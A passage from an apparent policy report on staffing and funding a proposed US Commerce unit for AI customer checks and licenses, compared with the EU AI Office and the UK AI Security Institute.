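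Commerce can transfer some money between its accounts itself. In fiscal 2025 it moved $19.1 million to BIS from NOAA, the department's weather and oceans agency, according to OpenOMB's *Operations and Administration*. That was a tenth of BIS's $191 million budget, and Commerce's spending laws have usually let such transfers increase an account by no more than that. A similar transfer would cover more than three-quarters of the unit's annual cost, and easily pay for the first dozen people. Commerce would have to notify Congress, and the next Secretary might not repeat the transfer, so it would work better as startup money than as long-term funding.

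### The European and British offices

The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024 and planned for about 140 staff. The office had more than 125 by 2025. Some staff promote European AI, fund research or work on robotics instead of regulating. Since August 2026, the office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

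Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. It tests models and does research but cannot fine anyone. It has offered up to £145,000 (roughly $190,000) for some technical jobs. That is close to the American pay limit, but it is a more competitive offer in Britain, where most professionals earn less. The institute also hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind early on, which made it easier to recruit others.

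| Office | Staff | Main job | Can it punish companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OICTS | 104 positions in 2023, perhaps 43 people in April 2026 | Foreign-adversary technology | Yes |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 | Regulating and promoting AI | Yes, since August 2026 for general-purpose models |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Testing and research | No |
| Proposed unit | About 58, in 70 positions | Customer checks and licenses | Yes, within existing laws |

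The unit would have 58 people, about half as many as either European office. That seems reasonable if NIST's center tests the models. If the unit had to test them itself, five AI researchers would be far too few.

The European office gained the power to fine about two and a half years after its founding, less than half the time between Trump's 2019 order and the vehicle rule. The EU's AI Act set the date in advance, so managers knew when they would need inspectors and lawyers, and companies knew when to expect them. Congress could do the same for the unit by setting the date when customer checks begin and funding hiring at least a year earlier.
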